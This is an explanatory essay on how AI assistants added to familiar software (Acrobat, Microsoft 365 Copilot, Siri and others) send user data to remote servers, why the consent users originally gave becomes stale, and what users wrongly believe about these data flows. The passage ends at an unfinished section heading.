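# Stale Consent: When Familiar Software Gains AI Features That Send User Data Elsewhere

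## What people agree to when they install software

Most people agree to a program's handling of their data once, when they install it and accept its licence agreement and privacy policy, and then use it for years. Since 2023 many software makers have used updates to add AI assistants to programs that people already had. These assistants often send documents, messages or the contents of the screen to remote servers, because the language models they use are usually too large to run on an ordinary laptop. A maker that treats the original agreement as permission for this new handling of data is relying on stale consent.

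Suppose a woman installed a PDF reader on her laptop in 2018. It opens, displays, searches and prints files without an internet connection, and the text of her documents stays on the laptop, as described in the privacy policy she accepted. In 2025 an automatic update adds a "Summarise" button. When she presses it, the program sends the text of the open document to the maker's server, which keeps it for twelve hours and passes it to a language model run by a second company. A summary appears beside the page a few seconds later. Neither company trains a model on the text, and if she never presses the button, her documents stay on the laptop. The update does not ask for her consent again, and the maker treats her 2018 agreement as covering the new feature.

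The fictional reader sends documents along almost the same route that Adobe (2026) describes for the business edition of Acrobat, its PDF program. When a user clicks the summary icon, Acrobat passes the document to Adobe's own service, which extracts the text, caches it for twelve hours and sends it to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models. Adobe says it has switched off logging at Microsoft's end and doesn't train any outside company's language models on customer data. One important difference from the fictional reader is that Acrobat asks the user first. According to Windows Latest's *Adobe AI features scanning document* (2024), the AI features don't process a document until the user has agreed to terms and then picked a feature for that document.

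Other familiar software has changed in the same way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, advises people to start by working out whether they already use AI tools. Its guide *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, last reviewed in August 2026, uses Grammarly as an example: someone who has had the grammar checker for a decade may not have noticed it slowly become an AI product that collects and stores much of what they type. The guide also cites Acrobat, "once a humble PDF reader", whose users may now send private documents to cloud services without meaning to. EFF does not say how many people are affected.

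### What makes consent valid

Data protection law has a fairly settled definition of valid consent, set out clearly in *What is valid consent?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *Consent* page notes that the guidance is under review after a change in the law. Consent must be informed, so the person must know who will handle the data, what they will do with it and why. It must be specific to those purposes. The person must be free to refuse without a penalty and able to withdraw consent easily at any time. They must also actively agree; silence and default settings do not count. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes much the same conditions in Indian law, including the rule that withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing.

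An update mainly undermines the first two conditions. In 2018 the woman could not have known about a server or a model that did not yet exist. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, saw this as a basic flaw in notice and consent, the practice of describing data handling in a text and treating acceptance as agreement. The practice assumes that people can grasp every relevant fact when they agree, and neither clearer policies nor broader wording fixes that. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes a hypothetical start-up that asks online platforms for their users' photos to train a generative model. The platforms hand over photos from people who once agreed to "sharing data with third parties". That phrase covers the start-up, but none of those people had decided anything about generative AI. The ICO's view is that "there is no such thing as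 'evolving' consent", so such consent is no longer specific enough.

The woman is still free to refuse, at least with the PDF reader, because she can ignore the button. She would be less free if the assistant ran on every document she opened. After seven years, her habits and annotated files are tied to that program, so leaving would be harder than declining would have been in 2018. Facebook users faced a similar choice in 2006, when News Feed began broadcasting their profile updates to their whole network. Hutton and Henderson (2017) point out in *Beyond the EULA* that users could escape the feature only by leaving the service.

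Users keep the legal right to withdraw consent, but to use it they have to know there is something to withdraw. Withdrawal also applies only from then on, since Article 7 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation, *Conditions for consent* (2020), provides that it does not make earlier processing unlawful. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) notes that a company that has already trained a model on somebody's text typically cannot remove that text's influence.

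Time weakens consent to software mostly because it gives the maker more chances to change the program and the user more time to forget what she accepted. If the PDF reader had never changed, the 2018 agreement would fit it just as well in 2026. The ICO's guidance says that consent is "likely to degrade over time", but its example is a gym whose members opt in to emails about getting in shape for their summer holiday. That consent ends with the summer because the request had a built-in end date.

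### The five parts of a data flow

Judging whether an update has changed anything that matters requires a way to describe where data goes and on what terms. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity provides one. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that each social setting has its own norms for collecting and sharing information, and that protecting privacy means following them. In this view, privacy has little to do with secrecy, so a patient can tell a doctor intimate things without losing privacy.

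The theory breaks a flow of data into five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the data is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The last is the condition under which the data moves, such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "with notice". In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) give the example of a patient who sends their own medical data to a doctor for a check-up, where the check-up is the transmission principle. Changing one parameter can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) gives the example of Fitbit users, who may be willing to share their fitness tracker readings with a doctor but consider it a violation if an insurer has them.

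Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that a description needs all five, because omitting any one leaves it incomplete and ambiguous. A typical privacy policy sentence, "We process your documents to provide our services", names no recipient, so it would have been true of the PDF reader both before and after the update.

Suppose the woman opens a letter about her blood tests. The flow looks like this:

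| Parameter | Before the update | After she presses "Summarise" | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman, who opens the file | The woman, though the program now transmits the text | Partly |
| Recipient | Nobody beyond the laptop | The maker's server, then the company that runs the model | Yes |
| Subject | The woman | The woman | No |
| Type of information | The text of a medical letter | The text of a medical letter | No |
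| Transmission principle | The text stays on the laptop so that she can read it, under the agreement of 2018 | The text leaves the laptop to produce a summary, and the server keeps it for twelve hours, still under the agreement of 2018 | Yes |

Strictly, the "before" column hardly describes a flow, because the theory deals with movement between parties and the woman was the only party. The update adds a recipient. But it is the same letter about the same person, so a rule that sorted data only into sensitive and ordinary would treat both columns the same. Engelmann and Nissenbaum object that such rules consider only the type of data. The woman would similarly miss the change if she judged by the file on her screen.

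A flow is not wrong just because it has changed. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu describe a further stage, in which one compares the new flow with the established one and asks who gains and who loses, how the change affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. A summary might greatly help a patient who cannot understand a lab letter. The two authors also separate this judgement from legality. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy.

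In contextual integrity, consent is one transmission principle among many, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise work that reduces privacy to enforcing consent. So if the woman clicked to agree again, that would not by itself make the new route appropriate. Hutton and Henderson combine contextual integrity and consent more modestly. They argue that the parties should renegotiate consent, instead of assuming it, if the recipient or the purpose changes. The five-part list is then used to detect the change, and the person decides what to do about it.

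### Stale consent, invalid consent and regret

Consent is stale when a user agreed to one way of handling data, that handling has since changed in a way that would matter to a reasonable user's decision, and the software maker still relies on the original agreement. A lawyer would call such a change material, though the legal tests for this differ from place to place. For example, sending a medical letter to two companies that never had access to it is a material change, but moving the maker's server to another room is not.

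Some consent was never valid because the box was already ticked, the person could not refuse without a penalty, or the request was buried in general terms. As a point about law, there is a good deal to the strict view that this describes nearly every installation click, so there was rarely any consent to go stale. But what the woman accepted in 2018 had less to do with the text above the button than with what a PDF reader evidently does. Her acceptance was real, and her understanding of the software was accurate until the update made it inaccurate. Stale consent like hers needs a new request about the new data flow, while consent that was never valid needs a proper first request.

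Regret is a different case. If the woman learns exactly where the text goes, presses the button anyway, and a year later wishes she had not, the data flow is the same but she has changed her mind. She needs the right to withdraw. In *Click Here to Consent Forever*, the legal scholar Bart Custers (2016) treats these cases as one when he calls consent outdated once it "no longer reflects a user's preferences". His proposed remedy, an expiry date on every consent, suits changes of mind fairly well but updates less well, because an update can arrive the day after a renewal.

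The woman deliberately asked for a summary by pressing "Summarise", and nothing was sent until she did, which is a reason to doubt that her consent was stale. But the ICO accepts that actions can imply agreement only as far as is obvious and necessary. For example, a person who drops a business card into a prize-draw box has agreed to enter the draw but not to receive marketing. Whether the woman agreed to send the letter to two companies therefore depends on whether that was obvious to her, and her seven years of using a program that did everything on the laptop suggest it was not. One Acrobat user, SacerdotisaDeGaia (2026), in *What does Adobe Acrobat do with the content it translates with AI?*, wrote of a document that "it should not even get out of my computer". This is a single forum post, but it shows someone using an AI feature without knowing where the text goes.

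The objection is stronger in the case of Acrobat, which shows users terms first. Even there, sending the text can take fewer steps than people might expect. Adobe says that in the business edition, clicking the assistant icon and selecting a document is enough to send the text to Azure OpenAI, which drafts suggested questions before the user has asked any.

Consent to an AI assistant can also go stale. Adobe (2024) told business customers that its cloud services deleted documents, prompts and answers after twelve hours, except for chat history and anything a user reported. By August 2026, the twelve-hour rule still applied to questions about a single document, but the product also had PDF Spaces, which are shared collections whose extracted text Adobe keeps in cloud storage. A podcast feature also sent chunks of a generated script to Google to be turned into speech. People who accepted the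 assistant in 2024 had agreed to share their data with fewer recipients.

### Four changes that people confuse

In April 2024 some users worried that Acrobat had begun to scan their files automatically. Deepak Bharadwaj, an Adobe vice president, told Windows Latest that "no customer content is used to train LLMs without customers' consent". His statement addressed training, but not whether Acrobat was reading people's files or sending them anywhere. A software update can change one of these practices without changing the others.

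The mildest case is new software on the device. Suppose the update to the woman's PDF reader had installed a language model on her laptop and done nothing else. She would have lost disk space and might reasonably resent it, but no document would have left the laptop, and her five-part list would be the same as it was in 2018.

New processing on the device goes a step further. The program uses that model to summarize her letter without any text leaving the laptop. But this creates a summary, and perhaps a searchable index, that anyone with access to the laptop might find.

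Software also sends data away to answer requests, as when a user clicks "Summarise". The software maker and the model company both receive the text, if only briefly.

Keeping user data for training departs furthest from what people agreed to at installation, because the data no longer serves the user's own purpose. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes how the link between the original consent and a model's later output weakens with each further round of training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats training as a new purpose that generally needs fresh consent under Indian law.

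Companies often promise not to train on users' data, and people can easily mistake this for a promise not to look at it. EFF makes the same point, and its figures on chatbots' private modes support it. Companies tend to promise no training in these modes, yet when EFF last reviewed its guide, Google's Gemini kept temporary chats for 72 hours, and ChatGPT and Claude kept them for 30 days. Companies may also use data for purposes other than answering a request or training a model. Adobe's help page on data usage says the company doesn't train generative models on customers' content unless they submit it to its stock-image marketplace. But Adobe reserves the right to analyse content on its servers to improve products, unless the user opts out. This doesn't apply to business accounts or to content that stays on the device. So when someone with a personal account uses a feature that sends a document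 from her laptop to Adobe's servers, Adobe may also analyse it to improve its products unless she has opted out, even if she didn't intend that use.

EFF suggests a rough test for people who cannot tell whether a feature runs on their device or sends data elsewhere. They can disconnect the device from the internet and try the feature. If it still works, it probably runs locally. The test cannot detect whether the company uses the data for training, because that happens on the company's side after the summary has come back.

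## Where data goes once an assistant is added

Suppose the woman with the PDF reader opens a 40-page contract and asks the new assistant, "Can I end this contract early without paying a fee?" In the few seconds before an answer appears, the program gathers text to go with her question, picks a place to send it and passes it to a model. She sees very little of this process, and some of that text may stay on other companies' computers after she has closed the file.

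### What starts a request

The fictional document reader sends nothing until the user presses Enter. Adobe's business edition of Acrobat sends the document earlier, to draft suggested questions, so someone who opens the assistant on a contract and closes it without asking anything has still sent the contract.

Some features run without a click, so people have less occasion to wonder where their text is going. An iPhone with Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, can summarise notifications as they arrive, and Apple says that models on the phone write these summaries. Windows Recall, which saves and indexes snapshots of the screen, also works in the background on the user's own machine.

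### What the program gathers

When a user asks an AI assistant in a PDF reader about a contract, the language model doesn't already have the contract's text, so the program must send it along with the question. This step is called context assembly. A PDF reader has only one obvious thing to include, the open document, but an assistant that covers someone's mail and files has thousands of items to choose from.

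Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. According to Microsoft, Copilot takes the user's prompt, adds relevant text from her files and other content, sends the enlarged prompt to a model, and checks the response before showing it. Microsoft says it can draw on emails, files, chats, meetings and information about the people she works with. A button called Work IQ controls access to this material, and it is on by default for people with the paid Copilot add-on. If the woman had asked her question in Copilot, the prompt might have included an email in which she complained to a colleague about the supplier.

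Copilot can fetch only what she could already open herself. That rule stops it from showing her a colleague's salary, but it doesn't settle whether Copilot should have sent her email to the model with a question about a cancellation fee. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026), which proposes a way to audit assistants built into operating systems, makes the same point about calendars. Permission to read an event doesn't determine whether the assistant may combine it with email, store a fact inferred from both, or put that fact in a message later. Copilot cites its sources, but the user sees the citations only after the model has received the text.

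An assistant can also send a surprising amount of data when asked a short question. Magid (2025), in *AppleStorm*, intercepted the traffic that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, sent from a Mac. When he asked "What is the weather today?", Siri sent Apple the coordinates of the café where he was working and a list of weather apps, including one inside a Windows virtual machine. It also sent the title of a confidential document from the note-taking app Notion, which had no apparent connection to the weather. Apple discloses in *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* that Siri sends the user's location with each request if Location Services is turned on for Siri.

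### How much text one question sends

The woman's question has ten words. We assume that the contract has 500 words per page, as dense single-spaced text might, that the program sends all of it, and that the maker adds 300 words of standing instructions for the model. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common rule of thumb for English is 100 tokens per 75 words.

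| What the model receives | Words | Tokens (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Her question | 10 | 13 |
| The contract (40 × 500 words) | 20,000 | 26,700 |
| The maker's instructions | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 20,310 | 27,100 |

She typed about one word in every 2,000 that reached the model. If the contract were double-spaced, with 300 words a page, it would come to 12,000 words, or 16,000 tokens, and her share of the text would still be very small.

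Some assistants search a document first and send the model only the passages that look relevant. If the search picks five 300-word passages from a 20,000-word contract, the model receives only 1,500 words, or 2,000 tokens. But the search has to cover the whole contract, so if it runs on the software maker's server, the maker still receives all 20,000 words. Earlier calls aren't stored in the model, so unless the provider keeps a temporary copy, the program has to send the text again with each follow-up question. If it sends the whole contract each time, five follow-up questions would bring the total to about 120,000 words.

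She is unlikely to notice any of this from her internet usage, because the contract is about 120 kilobytes as plain text, much less than a typical phone photo.

### Who can read the text on each route

Where the data goes depends first on what the device can run. *Empowering Edge Intelligence* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) puts the storage needed for GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, at about 800 gigabytes. Some of the models it lists for phones and similar devices have only one or two billion parameters. A model that small might manage a short email but do badly on a 27,000-token contract, so the contract will probably be sent off the laptop for processing.

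| Route | Who could read the contract | Evidence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| On-device processing | Anyone with access to the laptop or its files | Network tests that outsiders can repeat |
| Private cloud processing | Nobody, in normal operation; the operator, if it deliberately changed the system | Published records of the software, outside reviews |
| The maker's ordinary cloud | The maker, within its own rules | Privacy policies and contracts |
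| A third-party model provider | The model company, and usually the maker as well | A contract between the two companies |

Outsiders can check claims of on-device processing fairly directly. Magid typed "Hello" and "What is the time right now?" into Siri and saw no network traffic. But Chung and Badhe caution that local processing only determines where the computation happens. A local assistant can still send diagnostic reports to its maker.

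Private cloud processing tries to give data on remote servers privacy similar to that of data processed on the device. The server's hardware provides cryptographic evidence of the exact software it is running, which is called remote attestation, and the user's device should send requests only to servers that pass this check. The servers discard the data after answering, and their operators cannot log in to see it. Apple introduced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promises that its version makes user data available only to the user and to no one else, "including Google".

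Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its Private AI Compute system, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue employee. It cannot protect them from Google as an organisation. The phone trusts a key held in Google's internal systems, and only servers approved by another Google system can use that key, so Google could approve a server that copies the data. Google also makes the chips, which can process the text only once it is decrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are far too slow for language models. The review therefore supports a narrower promise than Google's, and it did not cover the phone apps that put the requests together.

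Apple lets outsiders inspect more than Google does. It publishes the software that runs on its servers. At launch, Google had published only digital fingerprints of its programs and planned wider inspection later. Chung and Badhe, who work for Google, accept that Apple offers stronger evidence than a privacy policy. They add that the independent examination of Private Cloud Compute covered how Apple provisions the servers but not how the AI service behaves. More importantly for the contract, Apple's protections begin only after the device has built the request, so they cannot show that the device included only what the question needed. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues in Meta's comparable system, eight of them high severity.

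When an assistant runs on an ordinary cloud, the maker's systems can read the user's text, and the user has to trust what the maker says about how it uses that text. Google says it doesn't review people's conversations with Gemini, its assistant, or use them to improve its models when they turn off their activity history. EFF says this appears to be an internal policy with no technical limit to enforce it.

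Sending the text to a model company adds another party. Microsoft uses outside AI companies, including Anthropic, the maker of Claude, for parts of Copilot. Microsoft says their contracts forbid them to use the data for anything except the service it hired them to provide. It publishes a list of these companies, and customers can subscribe to updates. The customer is usually an employer, so the person typing the question may never hear of a change.

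You can't tell who runs a model from its name. Microsoft runs some of OpenAI's models on its own Azure service. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* explains that in July 2026 the company also added models that OpenAI runs itself, which have a separate setting.

### Why one button can use different routes

Where the data goes can depend on how difficult the request is. Users ask Siri in the same way each time, but The Next Web reports that the rebuilt version Apple announced in June 2026 keeps simple tasks on the device, sends moderately complex ones to Apple's own Private Cloud Compute servers, and sends the most demanding ones to Google's data centres.

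In the European Union and a few neighbouring countries, Copilot normally runs its models inside what Microsoft calls the EU Data Boundary, but a setting called flex routing lets Microsoft run them in the United States, Canada or Australia at times of peak demand. Microsoft says that it encrypts the data in transit and, apart from some pseudonymised data, keeps stored data inside the boundary. Only an administrator can turn flex routing off. It is on by default for organisations that joined after 25 March 2026, and a notice to existing customers, reproduced in itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*, described it as on by default for them too.

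Region and account type also affect where data goes. When Microsoft brought in Anthropic as a supplier, it switched Anthropic's models on by default for most business customers but off in the EU, the UK and some neighbouring countries. A separate setting covers Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and Microsoft turns that one on by default for organisations in the same countries if they joined after 25 March 2026. An administrator in Paris who checked only the first setting could wrongly conclude that Claude was off in those apps too. Copilot Chat can also send search queries to Bing, and Microsoft handles those queries under different terms from the rest of the conversation.

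Finally, an update can change where a familiar feature processes data. The Recorder app on Google's Pixel phones now summarises transcripts in more languages with help from the cloud, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. In January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple promised in a joint statement that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute. Five months later, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that Private Cloud Compute would also run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA chips. Apple says that its devices will still trust only software it has approved, and that the full protections would be phased in over the summer. The January promise remained accurate, but the name "Private Cloud Compute" no longer meant only Apple's own data centres.

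Users get some information about where their data goes. Pixel owners can find Private AI Compute requests in a network log in their settings, and Copilot shows a label when it uses Claude. Chung and Badhe could not determine whether Apple's on-device models, Private Cloud Compute, Google's on-device Gemini Nano, or Recall give users adequate notice. They used only public documents, so the systems may notify people in ways that the companies haven't described.

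### A WhatsApp message that also reached Apple

Magid's best-known finding came from asking Siri to send "Good morning" to a contact on WhatsApp. He first had to disable a security check that normally hides some of Siri's traffic from interception. The Mac sent Apple a packet containing the text of the message, the recipient's phone number and other identifiers. The packet went to Siri's ordinary servers, which are not part of Private Cloud Compute.

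This didn't break WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, which protects messages in transit between two people's devices. Apple received its copy through Siri, and messages typed directly into WhatsApp were unaffected. Turning off the setting that lets Siri learn from WhatsApp made no difference. When Magid blocked Siri's connection to Apple's servers, the WhatsApp message still went out, so sending it evidently didn't require those servers.

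Magid reported this to Apple in February 2025. By his account, Apple acknowledged the problem in March and said it would work towards a fix. In July, it told him this was not a privacy issue with Apple Intelligence and pointed to the way other companies' apps use SiriKit, Apple's toolkit for connecting apps to Siri. EFF reports that Apple described the behaviour as expected for such apps.

Part of Apple's reply holds up. EFF notes that Siri's privacy policy discloses that dictated messages and recipients' numbers go to Apple, and Apple says it keeps no transcript unless the user has opted in to help improve Siri. Apple's claim that other companies' use of SiriKit is to blame is less convincing, because Magid saw the same behaviour with iMessage, Apple's own app, and with a test app he built by following Apple's documentation. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Apple (2025), which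 said that Siri handles requests on the device "whenever possible". Apple's example was reading out unread messages, whose contents stay on the device because Siri doesn't need to send them. Magid's blocking test suggests that Siri didn't need to send Apple the contents of outgoing messages either.

The evidence comes from one researcher's Mac, and his employer, Lumia Security, sells tools for monitoring AI use at work. Intercepted traffic can show what data left the Mac but not what Apple did with it. Apple has since rebuilt Siri, so the 2025 results may not apply to the current version.

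### What stays behind after the answer

The model's reply usually passes through another check before the user sees it. According to Adobe, a filter on Azure screens Acrobat's summary for breaches of Adobe's rules. Even Google's private cloud uses separate servers to check answers. The woman then reads, for example, that she can leave the contract after twelve months, but the answer doesn't list the copies that remain.

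The fictional reader keeps the text for twelve hours, but Copilot keeps more data for longer. According to Microsoft, it stores the user's prompt, the response and the citations as a history. She can delete that history, but Microsoft gives administrators tools to search it and to set how long the organisation retains it. If she asks about her employment contract on a work account, her employer may be able to read the question.

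Whether people review users' data or companies train on it depends heavily on the product and its settings. Microsoft says it doesn't train public models on company data. When EFF examined Gemini, Google by default stored conversations indefinitely, allowed human reviewers to see them and used them to train its products. It kept them for 72 hours if the user turned off activity history or used a temporary chat. Apple's human review of Siri requests applies to people who have opted in. According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, reviewers may also see related details, such as the names of the user's contacts or the apps on the user's devices.

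History pages show people some of the data that is kept, but not the temporary copies on servers. Their entries can also be too vague to help. EFF found that Gemini's activity log could describe an entry only as "Prompted a Communications query".

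## What people believe familiar software does with their data

The woman with the PDF reader believes that her documents stay on her laptop. She inferred this mostly from using the program, which worked even on trains where she had no signal. Researchers who study how people use computers call a belief like this a mental model. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett et al., 2026) describes mental models as partial, changing and sometimes wrong. It distinguishes functional models, which cover how to use a system, from structural models, which also cover how it works.

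After the 2025 update, she still knows how to use the program. The icon and the name are the same, files open with a double click, and the search box finds words. But her belief about where the text goes is now false, and nothing in her daily use of the program shows her that. She would have noticed within a minute if the update had moved the search box, but a summary that appears after a few seconds looks the same whether her laptop or a remote server wrote it.

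People also guess what data a program uses from what the program is for. Lin, Amini and colleagues (2012), in *Expectation and Purpose*, asked 179 Android users whether they expected popular apps to use sensitive data such as their location, and how comfortable they were with it. Nearly all were surprised that a flashlight app used their location, though hardly anyone would be surprised that a map app did. Participants who were told why an app wanted the data were generally more comfortable than those left to guess. By the same reasoning, people would not expect a PDF reader to send their documents to a server.

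A feature's name can mislead people even when the screen shows an accurate explanation. Private browsing modes stop the browser from keeping a history on the user's own device, but do much less to limit what websites and network providers can see. Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, showed each of 460 people one of 13 explanations of private browsing, 12 of them taken from real browsers, and asked what would happen in 20 situations. More than half thought Google would not save their searches in this mode even if they were logged in to a Google account. The browsers' explanations failed to correct most misconceptions, and some made particular misconceptions more common.

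### Who is missing from the picture

In *My Data Just Goes Everywhere*, Kang, Dabbish and colleagues (2015) asked 28 people to draw how they thought the internet works. People without a technical background drew simpler pictures that left out many of the organisations that handle the data. People with more detailed mental models saw more threats to their privacy, but the researchers found no direct relationship between technical background and what people did to protect themselves.

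Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, used drawings to study chatbots that connect to other services. They interviewed 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, who had used chatbots before. Each participant tried to book a New York hotel twice, once with Google's Gemini, which searched through Google Hotels, and once with ChatGPT, which used a plugin from the travel company Expedia. About half started with each chatbot. Participants used the researchers' account and invented personal details, and stopped before submitting the booking. They then drew where they thought their data had gone while thinking aloud.

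The researchers sorted the drawings into four mental models, according to the part the chatbot played.

| The chatbot is... | Route the participant described | Participants, for Gemini | Participants, for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key player that does the booking itself | User, chatbot, parent company | 4 | 0 |
| A medium that passes information to its parent company | User, chatbot, parent company, booking service | 4 | 0 |
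| A representation of the parent company, and the same thing as it | User, parent company, sometimes a booking service | 4 | 0 |
| An agent that deals directly with the booking service | User, chatbot, booking service | 9 | 21 |

These models affected whom people trusted. Those who saw Gemini as Google itself trusted it as much as they trusted Google, which reassured one participant and put off another. Those who saw Gemini as a key player judged the two separately. One thought Google had strict rules for personal data but doubted that Gemini followed them.

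With ChatGPT, all 21 participants left out OpenAI, which runs it and receives what people type. They included Expedia because they had noticed its logo on the screen. Gemini also displayed a Google Hotels logo, but most people overlooked it or took it as part of Google. This matters for retrofitted assistants because a maker that adds an assistant to its program usually gives it the program's look. If a second company runs the model, its logo may appear nowhere. Wang and colleagues consider all four mental models incomplete or inaccurate, and they recommend legally requiring companies to disclose which parties are involved.

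Participants worried much more about Gemini than about ChatGPT. The paper's results table shows 20 of 21 with privacy concerns about Gemini (though a passage in the text gives 14 of 15) and 5 of 21 with concerns about ChatGPT. Some feared that the companies would sell their data or let strangers see it, and six worried about surveillance. Wang and colleagues link the difference between the chatbots to people's simpler mental model of ChatGPT, but their own table casts some doubt on this. Of the nine participants who held the agent model for both chatbots, eight were concerned about Gemini but only three about ChatGPT. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT sent people to Expedia to finish the booking, while Gemini appeared to complete it and so seemed to handle the payment details.

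Most participants wanted a short, clear notice before the chatbot started collecting personal information, for example when it first asked for booking details. Some also wanted reminders. One suggested a notice every few months, and another suggested a bar across the top of the screen whenever the chatbot was collecting data. About half said the notice should ask for consent. Six thought ChatGPT didn't need a notice because it had not asked them for anything sensitive. Participants also wanted controls, such as automatic deletion once a task was finished and a page showing which companies held their data.

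People can also leave out a company whose name they know well. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people aged 62 to 85 who lived alone in New York. The researchers gave each of them an Amazon Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen that runs the voice assistant Alexa. After at least five weeks of use, they interviewed each person by phone or video, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants combined cards from a deck of 27 into data flows and judged whether each flow was appropriate. The deck was based on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, with plain labels such as "Who Receives" in place of "recipient".

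All five participants took "an Amazon employee" to mean a warehouse worker or delivery driver, not somebody who builds or monitors Alexa. One woman, who managed her own website, was sure that Amazon's employees would know what she bought but "can't hear me in my house". By default, Amazon saves people's requests to Alexa in the cloud. Participants also had trouble telling Alexa's own functions from those of other companies' apps, which all use the same voice. One woman blamed Alexa when Spotify's free service wouldn't play the song she had asked for.

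Once the cards named a recipient, the participants had clear views. All five would send their answers to a health questionnaire to their doctor, and none would send them to an Amazon employee or contractor. One woman first said that she didn't care who knew what she did, but then objected to her doctor learning what time she had filled in the questionnaire. Cuadra and colleagues suggest that she was thinking of paper forms, which don't record the time. She had applied an accurate belief about an old medium to a new one, much as the woman with the PDF reader did.

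A study of five people can't show how common these beliefs are, and the participants were new to the device. The interviews were also tiring, and one participant called hers "worse than going to school". Cuadra and colleagues take this as evidence against expecting people to specify every privacy preference by hand.

### Assistants inside browsers and office programs

Few studies look at assistants built into software that people use for something else. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 students at King's College London use Copilot in the sidebar of Edge, Microsoft's web browser. The students described their thoughts as they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend trip. Most thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results, which is fairly close to how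 it works. They gave it a lot of information quickly, and many thought more detail would bring better answers.

None of the 20 asked Copilot what would happen to their data. When the interviewers raised the subject, most were unconcerned unless the data might be used for advertising. One student realised only then that asking for halal restaurants would let Copilot infer her religion. Their silence is limited evidence, because they were doing set tasks in front of a researcher and few people would think to ask a browser sidebar about its data handling. Their ideas about what counts as AI may matter more. They all recognised Copilot as AI, but many were puzzled when asked how Instagram might use AI to suggest cafés. One said that AI was "on my phone, not on my laptop", although the interview was about an assistant running on a laptop. People who think of AI as a chatbot on their phone have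 little reason to look for it in a PDF reader.

Office workers often rely on their employer's judgement. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gave 300 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot in a six-month trial in 2024. *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 27 of them. Several were confident about privacy because the organisation had its own version of Copilot. "There's nothing that's leaving the organisation," said one. Another assumed that CSIRO had made all the necessary checks before approving the trial.

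Staff have good reason to trust a service that their employer has a contract for more than a public chatbot, but their prompts still leave the organisation's own computers. Participants were surprised by what Copilot could access. One found that it could open her files in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, and was "reassured" about security "yet also a bit concerned". She may well have known that Microsoft stored those files, but she was surprised that the assistant could use them.

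People can be wrong about how long a company keeps their data even when they know which company has it. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google smart speakers and played them recordings from their own devices. Almost half did not know that the companies kept recordings permanently and that users could review them. Only a quarter had ever looked at their recordings, and very few had deleted any. People also misunderstand AI training. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) found that British chatbot users often mistakenly assume that deleting their data, or opting out of training, removes what a model has already learned from it.

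Some people also take a tool's popularity as a sign that their data is safe. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, interviewed 21 Americans between August and October 2025 about AI tools, including features built into other apps and devices. Fourteen said popularity had influenced which tools they adopted, and ten of those took it as a sign of better security and privacy. One reasoned that if he had a problem with ChatGPT, "everybody else will have a problem, too". Popularity might be a reason to expect a company to fix a fault quickly, but it doesn't show where the data goes. This reasoning is especially easy to apply to retrofitted assistants, because makers tend to add them to programs that already have millions of users.

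People sound much less relaxed when asked directly about giving an assistant access to their data. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). The respondents were unwilling to let a chatbot see their emails, search history or devices, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. People often share more in practice than they say they would in surveys. Still, a separate chatbot usually has to ask for access to a user's email, which gives her a chance to refuse. When an assistant is added to a mail program that already holds her messages, she might never be asked.

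### Two false alarms about AI training

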